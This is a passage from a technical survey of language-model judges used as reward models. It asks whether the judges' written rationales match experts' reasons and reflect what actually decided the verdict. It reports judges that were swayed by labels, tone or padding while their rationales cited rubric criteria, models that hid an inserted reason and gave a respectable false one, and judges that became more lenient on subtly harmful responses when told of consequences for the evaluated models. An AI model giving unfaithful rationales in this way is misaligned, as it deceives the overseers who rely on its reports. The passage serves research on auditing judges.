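DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, show how often a judge might agree with an expert's verdict but give different reasons. They asked three language-model judges whether chatbot answers to medical questions left out anything important, and compared the judges' explanations with clinicians' notes and criteria. In one case, the judge and the clinician both called an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete. The clinician wanted advice to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's explanation listed different omissions: signs that the user should stop and seek care, and conditions such as preeclampsia that could make lifting unsafe.

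A judge and the clinicians both found an answer incomplete in 8,725 cases. The judge identified the same omission as the clinicians in 24.6 percent of them, gave partly overlapping reasons in 45.2 percent, and gave entirely different reasons in 30.2 percent. DeLucia and colleagues point out that a system that revised answers using the judge's reasons would fix the wrong gaps. For example, it would add a paragraph on preeclampsia to the pregnant user's answer but still no warning about dropping a weight.

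The 30.2 percent is not a count of bad reasons, though. A warning about preeclampsia seems like a sensible thing to ask for, and the comparison measured only whether the judge had found the clinician's concern. Agreement on the verdict was also easy to reach by luck. The judges hardly did better than chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, and 77 percent of the HealthBench answers were incomplete anyway. Many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences, in which case different reasons are what one would expect. (GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also did the matching of reasons.)

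Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can support one verdict, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models don't often disagree with the reference explanations. With reasoning, GPT-5 had a spurious rate of 11.7 percent on HelpSteer3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 12.5 percent.

The paper's evidence is less convincing because Gemini 3 Pro has three roles in it. It wrote the reference explanations, decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, and was itself one of the judges, with the lowest spurious rate, 5.6 percent. It based the HelpSteer3 explanations on human comments, but for the other two benchmarks it was told only which response was correct and had to generate the reasons itself. On PPE-Preference, its accuracy was 62.7 percent, lower than that of most of the other large models, yet its spurious rate was just 1.6 percent. This could happen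 if Gemini 3 Pro is more likely to accept reasons that resemble those it generates.

This can't explain the low rates for GPT-5 and Claude. But models from different companies may share habits of argument that people don't, as the comparison with clinicians suggests. Lai and colleagues checked the grader against people on 53 rationales from Qwen3-14B and found close agreement (an F1 of 0.90). That supports the grader's decisions about whether two explanations match, but it doesn't show that the reference explanation was the only good one.

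The results for HelpSteer3 also depend heavily on how agreement is measured. In the Qwen team's test, which covers every reason the experts gave, even the best models found only about 40 percent of them. In Lai and colleagues' test, which covers only the decisive ones, Gemini 3 Pro's reasons matched the reference in 94 percent of its correct verdicts. Neither score is much use as an absolute measure of how sound a judge is, but each can still show that one judge reasons better than another.

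Researchers can avoid this problem by building pairs of responses with only one difference that matters. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write a correct answer and a copy with one planted error, so the researchers knew in advance what a good rationale should mention. Among the correct verdicts they examined on a subset of difficult pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's rationale supported the verdict in 91.7 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 44.4 percent.

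Those percentages are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 75 to 100 for Haiku and 11 to 78 for Flash. Li and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. The grader was also too strict about rationales for omissions, so the true rates may be higher. Still, the design is good because a judge can't lose credit for finding another valid difference.

None of these comparisons shows whether the judge's reasons are faithful, because showing that requires causal tests. A judge rewarded for writing the reasons experts write may learn to produce them while choosing on some other basis. The Qwen team saw something similar when they rewarded a judge only for its reasons and its verdicts stopped matching its reasoning.

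### Checking reasons without a reference explanation

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, present DeCert, a method that doesn't compare the judge's reasons with anyone else's explanation. It treats a rationale as an argument and scores it on three things:

- **Soundness**, in a narrower sense than elsewhere here: whether the claims are true of the responses, and whether each inference follows from its premises.
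- **Coverage**: whether the rationale deals with the issues that should decide the comparison. A language model lists up to six of these without seeing the rationale.
- **Decision support**: whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), so it is zero if any one of them is zero.

Decision support depends on a weighted list of criteria. For science and code questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose the judge chooses A, and let dₖ run from −1 if B is clearly better on criterion k to +1 if A is. DeCert assumes the worst about any criterion that the rationale leaves unsettled, which gives the margin

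M = Σ_settled wₖdₖ − Σ_unsettled wₖ

and a score of (1 + M)/2. If the rationale establishes only that A is more correct, then M = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the score is 0.40. If it also shows that A follows the instructions better, M = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score is 0.65. The margin is now positive, so A wins whatever the truth about completeness and clarity.

An example from the paper shows how much two rationales for the same verdict can differ. The question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A divides the distance by the speed of light and gets about 6.62 hours. Response B converts seconds to hours incorrectly and gets about five minutes. Qwen3-8B judged the pair twice and chose A both times. In one rationale it identified the conversion error, but in the other it called "about 5 minutes" factually correct and preferred A mostly for its presentation.

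| | Finds the error | Misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall | 0.981 | 0.488 |

A judge trained only on verdicts would earn the same reward for both rationales. DeCert uses such pairs to teach the judge to prefer the first. Sun and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter judges this way, and both became more accurate than versions trained on the same data using only verdicts. The judges' reasons also moved closer to people's, although the training included no human explanations. On the Qwen team's HelpSteer3 reasons, the average-precision score rose from 0.206 to 0.262.

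The disagreement over reasons still partly affects DeCert, because its list of important issues serves partly as a reference explanation. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, the model they used to write these lists, with human annotators on 500 examples. It found only 29 percent of the issues that people had listed, and GPT-4o found 30 percent. A rationale could therefore lose credit for omitting an issue that only the model listed, or get full credit while omitting issues that people considered important.

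Omissions were also the hardest flaw to detect when the researchers deliberately damaged rationales. The overall score dropped noticeably for 89.5 percent of the rationales with fabricated evidence, but for only 67.4 percent of those with key issues removed. It also dropped for about a fifth of the rationales with only true but irrelevant details added.

### What a fixed rubric would change

Most of the judges in these comparisons chose between two responses without a fixed rubric. The Qwen team's prompt allowed the judge to consider "any criteria you find appropriate". Under such a prompt, it can be hard to say whether a reason is good. The user who wanted ads for Tips wrote "count limit 100" without saying 100 of what. The experts and o3 took it to mean characters, which would put A over the limit. But A's four ads total fewer than 100 words, so if the user meant words, o3's objection is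 wrong.

A rubric could settle this by requiring that each ad be under 100 characters, name the product and mention playing in advance. A correct judge would then fail A on length and on the product name, and fail B on playing in advance. These are the three human reasons that o3 found, and with this rubric an auditor could get them from the verdicts of a judge that writes no rationale. A rationale would still help show which ads were too long. The appeal of B's emoji would no longer be a good reason, because no criterion rewards emoji.

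Weights would help with the disagreement between judges and clinicians. When a judge called an answer incomplete and the clinicians didn't, the missing item was usually something the clinicians considered optional. They disagreed about how serious an omission has to be, and a rubric can state that. In the part of the study where judges had clinician-written criteria, their scores agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77. DeLucia and colleagues say this is because checking a given list is easier. They left that part out of their comparison of reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges' reasons also came closer to the clinicians'.

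A rubric doesn't guarantee sound reasons. Qwen3-8B had the weighted criteria in its prompt when it wrote that five minutes was correct. Its score of 1 for decision support means it judged A better on every criterion needed to support its decision, including correctness. An auditor with the rubric and those verdicts would have found nothing wrong, because only the rationale showed that the judge had missed the conversion error.

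## Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The rationale in which Qwen3-8B labeled "about 5 minutes" correct is useful only if it describes how the judge reached its verdict. A developer who trusts the rationale might train the judge on unit conversions. But that training would not fix the fault if the judge chose response A for its tidy layout and added the remark about accuracy afterwards.

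Reading the rationale more closely can't show whether its reasons produced the verdict, since a judge that relies on a label can write the same words as one that doesn't. A rationale written after the verdict can't have caused it, although the same internal processing may have produced both. If the rationale comes first, it can influence the verdict, but something else in the prompt may have shaped both.

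The cue-invariance test changes an irrelevant detail and reruns the judge. If the verdict changes by more than it does between identical runs, and the rationale still mentions only the quality of the response, the rationale has left out a cause of the verdict.

### Equivalent summaries with different labels

Tapwal and colleagues ran this test on a new set of 1,000 summaries. The source documents were 500 to 1,200 tokens long and covered business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. They avoided well-known datasets because the judges might have seen them in training.

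In at least 97% of comparisons, their judges preferred summaries by language models to those by older programs that copy sentences from the document. A judge that seemed to favour the label "LLM" might therefore just have been choosing the better summary. To rule that out, the main experiments used two paraphrases by the same language model. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

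Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** one summary carries the label of a language model and the other that of a traditional program. (For the paraphrases, this is only the assignment that the researchers treated as correct.)
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** badges that look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decides with the swapped labels, then sees the original ones and may change its verdict.

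The shift in verdict toward a label is

shift = max(0, p_label − p_blind)

where p is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the summary that the label favours. Similar measures count movement toward the other summary and into ties. For explanations, the researchers took the pairs on which the verdict stayed the same and measured

drift = (1 − cos(e_label, e_blind)) / 2

Here e is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Identical explanations have a drift of 0.

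The five judges were small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each judged summaries under three protocols. In the direct protocol, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the criteria protocol, it first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first protocol, it wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict, and then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit.

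The table shows how many times in 1,000 each judge chose the summary labeled as a language model's in the Truth condition, first without labels and then with them.

| Judge | Direct | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
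| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

The labels moved direct verdicts by 29 to 49 percentage points, criteria verdicts by 55 to 71, and evidence-first verdicts by at most 1. The gap between direct and criteria verdicts is partly an artefact, because direct judges never declared a tie and so started near 500, and three of them reached the maximum. The criteria judges had more room to move, but they also had more correct verdicts to lose, because without labels they had rightly called most pairs ties. With labels, Gemma's ties fell from 840 to 215.

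The results with swapped labels are harder to interpret. Most choices stayed with the same summary after the swap, whereas judges that preferred whatever was labelled as a language model's work should have switched to the other one. Under the criteria protocol, Qwen picked the same summary 867 times before the swap and 861 times after it. The paper's shift scores for this condition don't match its own counts, either. The placebo badges also changed verdicts, and pushed Qwen toward the opposite summary. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the experiment doesn't establish a consistent preference for one label.

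When the judges saw the original labels after deciding with the swapped ones, they changed 76 to 85 percent of direct verdicts, 76 to 82 percent of criteria verdicts and 5 to 22 percent of evidence-first verdicts.

The explanations also changed in cases where the verdicts stayed the same. The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 is oddly high, since two texts with unrelated embeddings would score 0.5 on this formula. Another measure, whether an explanation's wording leaned toward the description of the favoured label, separated the judges better, at about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and no more than 0.10 for the rest. The study reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so small differences between judges mean little.

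### How criteria can help a judge rationalise

Labels that name a response's source are a limited model of what happens in training, because all the responses in a GRPO group come from the same policy and would carry the same label. A policy can control its style, though, and Tapwal and colleagues also tested style by padding one summary with redundant text, or making its tone more assertive, without changing its content.

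Here the criteria protocol did worst. Padding moved its verdicts toward the padded summary by 9 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 11 for direct verdicts and at most 2 for evidence-first ones. Its explanations also used language that matched the padding most often, in 48 to 70 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 55 percent for direct verdicts and 15 to 26 percent for evidence-first ones. An assertive tone had similar effects.

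The rationales seem to use the rubric's criteria to justify preferences for irrelevant features. They describe a padded summary as "more complete" and an assertive one as "more accurate" or "more fluent". An auditor who knows the rubric will find this reassuring, because these are the qualities the judge was supposed to assess. Putting a rubric in the prompt can therefore make an unfaithful rationale harder to spot.

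The published prompt for the criteria protocol requires only an overall verdict and a short explanation, so it resembles the implicit aggregation described earlier more than a set of yes-or-no verdicts combined by a formula. "Completeness" is also a vague criterion, and padding could satisfy it more easily than a specific one, such as whether a summary names all three main risks.

### What it costs to lock the evidence

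Without labels, the evidence-first judges declared between 824 and 937 ties per 1,000. Ties were correct for these paraphrases, but a judge that declared every pair a tie would be unaffected by labels and still fail to tell a good summary from a bad one.

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested a stricter version of the method on ordinary pairs of answers, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One call extracted the evidence, and the next decided from that record without seeing the answers. Over 24,000 judgments on three datasets, Singh compared this with standard judging and with a single call that asked for evidence and a verdict together. Relative to the single call, locking the evidence lowered agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 points and raised inconsistency when the answers were swapped by 8 to 10 points. The single call did about as well as standard judging.

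Locking appeals to an auditor because, if the scoring call sees only the notes and the rubric, a label can affect the score only through the notes, which the auditor can read. But the label can still affect which passages the judge notes, and the scoring call can't check the notes against the report. If the first call records that the report contains no figure for legal costs when there is one on page 12, the second call can't correct the mistake.

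Singh concludes that such a record can support an audit but shouldn't replace the answers when the judge decides. That seems right, but a judge that sees both the record and the answers may base its verdict on something it never wrote down. The verdict is then no longer guaranteed to rest on the record alone, so the auditor still has to test for other influences.

### Influences the rationale leaves out

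Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, counted how often rationales mention a label that moved the verdict. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. A sentence after the responses gave each one an invented origin, such as its date or its author's education, and the researchers then swapped the labels. They measured the resulting change in how often the judge chose the first response. A few of their results show how loosely influence and mention can be connected:

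| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

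Most judges in the study hardly ever mentioned the labels. The date of a factual answer may be relevant, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date, but GPT-4o should then have given that reason in its rationales. The last row shows the opposite mismatch: the label appears in nearly half of the rationales but barely changes the verdicts overall, though changes to individual verdicts may have cancelled out. An auditor who searched these rationales for bias would have identified the wrong bias in Qwen and found none in Claude.

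The judges in that study gave their choice before their reason. A reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, so the trace might show more of what influenced the verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) examined such traces in *Context Over Content*. They asked three judges whether each of 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, was safe or unsafe. The prompt sometimes included a short note on the consequences for the models under evaluation: retraining or permanent removal for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores.

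DeepSeek-R1-32B, the reasoning model, changed the most on the two safety benchmarks. It called 33.1 percent of one benchmark's subtly harmful responses unsafe when given no note, but only 23.3 percent when given a note about deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected that note to make judges stricter.

A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 traces the model wrote with a note in the prompt. If the search worked, this would be strong evidence that reading the reasoning won't reveal the influence. But the search may have failed, because the keywords include ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and it would be surprising if thousands of discussions of harmful material never used any of them.

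The effect on verdicts is also less uniform than the 9.8-point drop suggests. Of the 72 combinations of judge, response type and note in the paper's safety benchmark tables, the judges became more lenient in 46, stricter in 16 and no different in 10. Thirty of the 46 were on HarmBench, one of the two benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 sampled its answers with some randomness, so some of its verdicts may have changed even without a note. Each judge saw each response only once per condition, so there is no second run without a note to measure that variation.

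If the leniency is real, subtracting the group's mean wouldn't remove all of it, because the largest drops were for subtly harmful responses. Those responses would gain reward relative to clearly safe ones, so the policy would learn to produce more of them.

### When reasoning does change the answer

A model's written reasoning sometimes affects its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the traces of three reasoning models, none of which was acting as a judge. The models had to list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without inserted text, they included the expected name, such as Einstein, more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers then started the trace with a reason to leave that name out, and the model continued as if it had written the reason itself.

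The expected name now appeared in only 7 to 44 percent of answers, depending on the model and the reason. So text in a trace can change an answer, but this doesn't show how often a model's own reasoning does.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the name out. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in 1.0 to 17.9 percent of cases. When the reason was more plausible, such as pseudoscientists' use of Einstein's name, the rates were 14.2, 35.3 and 70.9 percent. When the models didn't disclose the inserted reason, they usually gave an unrelated, respectable one, such as wanting to represent more fields.

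For a reward model, this suggests saving the reasoning written before the verdict instead of asking the judge for an explanation afterward. The advantage may be small. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether explanations help other language models predict how the explained model will answer altered questions. It found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning over explanations written after the answer.

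### Changing what the explanation names

Adding labels can expose an influence that the rationale omits. Testing whether the stated reason had any effect requires changing exactly what the rationale names and seeing whether the decision changes.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this with models that rated the risk of user prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to extract data or a request for illegal advice. The model gave its rating and named the three types of risk that had influenced it most. For each type of risk f, the researchers calculated

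necessity(f) = share of reruns in which the rating changes when f is removed

sufficiency(f) = share of reruns in which the rating stays the same when f is the only risk left

Across eight models and settings, the order in which models named the risks had an average correlation of 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency, so the explanations were informative but not dependable. Models most often named attempts to bypass safety rules, but requests for harmful content affected the ratings most. In 25.8 percent of cases, a risk the model hadn't named was more necessary than the weakest one it had named. More reasoning helped in one respect. With no reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 left out a risk more sufficient than one it named in 25 percent of ratings, compared with 3 percent at high effort.

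If a decision stays the same when the stated reason is removed, that doesn't prove the explanation false, because several reasons may each be enough. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which rules it out. A language model explains that the family's assets are too high, which is true, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be refused because of the home.

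The general condition is simple. Let each reason R be a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal, and let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant could change without asking for something else. Some change to C can reverse the decision only if

C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

To show what could have reversed a refusal, an explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from every reason for it. Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules for benefits and computer access. Among 17,859 explanations that fully covered one true reason for a refusal that had several, 37 percent cited nothing that could have reversed the refusal.

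Those refusals came from fixed rules, and the language models only explained them, so the study isn't evidence about whether models describe their own decisions faithfully. It does show how to avoid wrongly accusing a judge of giving a false reason. Suppose board summary A invents both the renegotiated loans and a new finance director, and the rationale mentions only the loans. Deleting the sentence about the loans leaves the verdict at 0, as it should, because the invented finance director remains. The auditor should first ask the judge to list every unsupported claim. In Arunkumar's study, a similar request for every applicable rule made explanations more useful for all 14 open models that had much room to improve.

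Now suppose the loans are A's only invention, and the prompt still labels A as the work of a small, cheap model. Three judges could all fail A and write the same rationale about loans, yet behave differently when the auditor edits the input:

| What the judge sees | Judge follows the claim | Judge follows the label | Either is enough to fail A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan claim and label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
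| Loan claim only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Label only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The auditor can identify the judge that follows the loan claim by deleting that claim, but also has to remove the label to tell the other two apart. If the verdict is still 0 with both removed, the cause is something else, perhaps the prose or a misreading of another sentence. Before drawing any conclusions, the auditor should run the unedited version several times to see how much the verdict varies.

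The auditor can also add the loan claim to summary B, which sticks to the report. If B then fails, the claim is enough to produce a 0 in a different text. This is the only convenient way to test a pass, because "every claim has support" gives the auditor nothing specific to delete. The test suits this criterion because one sentence decides the verdict. If the judge calls a summary unclear to a non-specialist because of its "dense style throughout", the auditor would have to rewrite the whole summary and couldn't tell which edit changed the verdict.

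### When an unfaithful rationale points to a real fault

A defender of rationales could reply that most of this doesn't matter, because the auditor can check the judge's point about the loans against the report regardless of what caused the 0. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, sets a similar standard, under which outsiders should be able to verify scoring decisions independently of the judge's reasoning. It cites RULERS, a method that requires the judge to give evidence for every scoring decision. On this view, a rationale is there to help the auditor find the relevant evidence, and it can do that even if it misstates what caused the score.

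That is enough for a single disputed verdict, but an audit of training needs more, even if the auditor confirms every rationale. Suppose the policy writes 100 board summaries in an assertive tone and 100 in a cautious one, and 40 of each contain an invented claim. The judge checks the cautious ones more strictly, so it fails all 40 of the faulty cautious summaries but only 10 of the faulty assertive ones. The auditor confirms that each of the 50 failed summaries contains an invented claim. But 90 percent of the assertive summaries pass and only 60 percent of the cautious ones do, so the policy learns to write assertively.

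Every statement in this example's rationales is true, but none of them mentions tone. To find the problem, the auditor has to check passes as well as failures, and a general rationale helps least with the passes. A record that pairs each claim in a summary with a passage from the report would speed up that check. The auditor could also rewrite some of the cautious summaries in an assertive tone, without changing their claims, and count how many of the failures become passes.

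## Criteria that the judge writes for each query

Rewriting a cautious summary in an assertive tone tests the judge only if the rubric stays the same. Many reward models now write new criteria for each query, often after reading the responses, so a change of tone can alter the criteria as well as the verdicts. Developers accept this because a rubric that fits every query can't list the three main risks in one company's report, and nobody has time to write a separate rubric by hand for each of 100,000 prompts.

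These generated principles fall between fixed rules and free judgment. Suppose a judge has read both board summaries and prefers B, perhaps for its tone. It then writes the original board rubric with two weights swapped, so that inventing nothing counts for more than naming all three risks. It applies this rubric correctly, and B scores 0.8 to A's 0.6. If the judge had preferred A, it could have kept the original weights.

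The judge passes a test of rubric adherence here, even though a preference for a certain tone decided which response won. The rubric serves as a rationale for that existing preference, so the auditor has to check whether it faithfully explains the decision.

Four questions help to sort these systems:

- Does the model write the criteria before it sees the responses?
- Do the same criteria apply to every response to the query?
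- Can a person review the criteria before they produce a reward?
- Does anyone keep them afterwards?

For the original board rubric, all four answers are yes. The more answers are yes, the more the text works as a rubric, and the auditor mainly has to test whether the verdicts follow it. A text with more no answers works more as a rationale, and its faithfulness matters more.

Because the judge writes the criteria before it sees the responses, it can't choose criteria that favour a response it already prefers. Using the same criteria for every response in a GRPO group makes their rewards comparable. If the judge scored response A on coverage and response B on accuracy, the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 would mean very little. An auditor can't start without the criteria, and saving them takes only some disk space.

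### How DeepSeek-GRM produces a reward

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, present DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters. It reads the query x and the set of responses Y, writes principles P, and then writes a critique C:

P ~ p_θ(x, Y)

C ~ r_θ(x, Y, P)

The symbol ~ means the model samples the text, so another run can give different principles. The same θ appears in both lines because one model writes both texts. Software then extracts a score from 1 to 10 for each response.

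In practice, the judge writes its own criteria, weights, analysis and scores in one continuous output. The prompt contains four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and an instruction to add criteria specific to the query, with weights. The judge then analyses the responses and gives each an "overall comprehensive score". No formula uses the weights, so the aggregation is implicit even though the weights are written out.

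Training begins with examples from an older DeepSeek model. The researchers kept outputs that scored the correct response highest and dropped queries that the older model got right on all three attempts. For some examples, they put the right answer in the prompt. They noticed shortcuts in some of the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

The next stage trains the judge itself with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When there are several responses, an output earns +1 if it gives the best response a higher score than every other response, and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't assess the principles, so a poor set still earns +1 if it leads to the right choice, and an error in the critique can result in −1 even when the principles are excellent.

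Before building the system, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. They used Chat Hard, a set of difficult conversation pairs, and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
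| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o's own principles did not help it. The filtered ones helped a little. To select them, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times per item, then kept the principles whose scores matched the known answer. A new query has no known answer to filter by, so the last column is a generous estimate of what better principles could achieve.

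After training, writing principles does improve DeepSeek-GRM's scoring. The model averaged 69.9 across the benchmarks with principles and 67.5 without them. With eight samples per query, the averages were 70.6 and 68.0. These results don't show that the model's scores follow the principles it writes.

Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-GRM's principles to GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard rose to 78.1. This is better evidence that the principles contain usable information, because a different model read them. But DeepSeek-GRM had seen both responses when it wrote the principles, so the principles may have contained hints about which response to choose.

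### A vote between different rubrics

DeepSeek-GRM becomes more accurate when it judges the same responses several times. Each of the k samples has its own principles, and the final reward is the total score:

S*ᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Here Sᵢⱼ is the score of response i in sample j. Suppose the model judges the two board summaries three times, and that each score happens to follow exactly from the weights. (A fails only on its invented claim, and B only on the missing risk.)

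| Sample | Criteria and weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names all risks 50%, length 30%, clarity 20% | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | No invented claims 80%, clarity 20% | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Clarity 40%, length 40%, names all risks 20% | 10 | 8 |
| Total | | 22 | 23 |

B wins by a point, although A scores higher on two of the three rubrics. No single rubric explains the result. An auditor who reads only the first would conclude that invented claims carry no penalty, and one who reads only the second would conclude the same about missing risks.

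The auditor could average the weights into a combined rubric: 26.7 percent each for clarity and for inventing nothing, and 23.3 percent each for length and for naming the risks. Under that rubric, B beats A 76.7 to 73.3, which matches the vote. But nobody wrote the combined rubric, and three new samples would produce a different one. If the board objects to the result, it has no criterion it can edit to change how the next summary is judged.

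The reconstruction also depends on scores that follow the weights, and DeepSeek-GRM's don't have to. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains that the "real time prices" in a table of cryptocurrencies are wrong. Response 1 admits that it has no live data and explains how to find some. Response 2 supplies new prices. The model writes six weighted criteria and reports how each response does:

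| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate real-time prices | 30% | weak | good |
| Guidance on analysis | 20% | good | weak |
| Updated table | 15% | weak | good |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | good | weak |
| Warning about risk | 10% | included | included |
| Recommended sources | 10% | included | included |

If "good" and "included" count as passes, Response 1 earns 55 percent and Response 2 earns 65. But the model gave Response 1 a score of 7 and Response 2 a score of 5. The benchmark also labels Response 2 as better, so Liu and colleagues list this as a failure. Many readers would agree with the model's scores, because a chatbot without live data must have made up the new prices. Whichever response is better, an auditor who had the criteria, the weights and the model's findings would have wrongly predicted that the model would prefer Response 2.

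In another of the paper's examples, the model compares two JavaScript functions, of which only Response 2 is correct. In one of three samples, it sets weights for four coding criteria but doesn't use them. Instead, it marks the responses on the four general criteria from the prompt and scores both 8. It also calls the correct formula a mistake. The other two samples favour Response 2, which wins the vote 27 to 20. Voting improved the reward here, but an auditor has to read three rubrics and three critiques, and one critique is wrong about the code.

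The most accurate version adds a scalar model that rates each sample's principles and critique without explaining its ratings, and only the higher-rated half of the samples count. With 32 samples, this raised the average from 71.0 to 72.8. If the scalar model had rejected the second sample for the board summaries, A would have won by 20 to 13, and the only recorded reason for rejecting that sample would have been its low rating.

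### Separating the rubric from the verdict

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar single output but makes it easier to follow. The judge first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the criteria and weights, evaluates the two responses by quoting or summarizing them, and names a winner. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its solution, so an auditor has a worked answer to check instead of a rubric.

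RM-R1 has both responses in its context throughout, and reinforcement learning rewards only its verdict. The earlier training stage is more worrying for an auditor, because Chen and colleagues had stronger models, such as o3, write the examples by justifying the response already marked as preferred. RM-R1 therefore learned to write rubrics by imitating rationalisations, though this doesn't show that its own rubrics are rationalisations.

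Other systems have a separate model write the rubric. For *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model compared a preferred response with a rejected one and wrote hard rules, which capture explicit requirements in the query, and principles, which describe broader qualities. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge using it picked the preferred response. They then trained a rubric writer and a judge on the rubrics they kept.

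In one test, a user asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Response B has richer imagery but too many paragraphs, and two judges without a rubric choose it. The OpenRubrics judge treats the paragraph limit as a requirement and chooses A, while describing B as more vivid. An auditor can confirm the deciding factor by counting paragraphs.

When the trained system judges a new pair, its rubric writer reads both responses before writing the rubric. Liu and colleagues say that developers can save time by storing and reusing rubrics. But a rubric written to distinguish two responses may not cover the main fault in a third. Reuse would make the rewards more comparable, but they might be based on the wrong criteria.

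The rubric writer in *CDRRM* also sees both responses. To prepare its training data, a larger model assesses each response with quoted evidence, then condenses the differences into a short rubric. The researchers wanted shorter lists because they suspected that many criteria were redundant. When they deleted criteria at random from existing rubrics and retrained the judge, accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65 percent, perhaps because the remaining criteria overlapped with the deleted ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that seven criteria in a rubric are seven separate influences on the verdict.

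An 8-billion-parameter judge with no special training averaged 85.8 percent across three benchmarks when it used CDRRM's rubrics, compared with 83.5 percent for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. CDRRM's criteria may be better, or the rubric writer could have chosen a response itself and passed that choice on through the criteria, since it had read both responses and had trained on pairs with known winners. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, but giving the judge the same rubrics with new responses would help to tell them apart.

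Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, rule out this kind of hint. In their system, Rubric-ARM, the rubric writer sees only the query:

r ~ π_r(· | x)

The judge then receives the query, the rubric r and two responses. During online policy training, it compares the responses in both orders under the same rubric, and the reward is the average of the two results.

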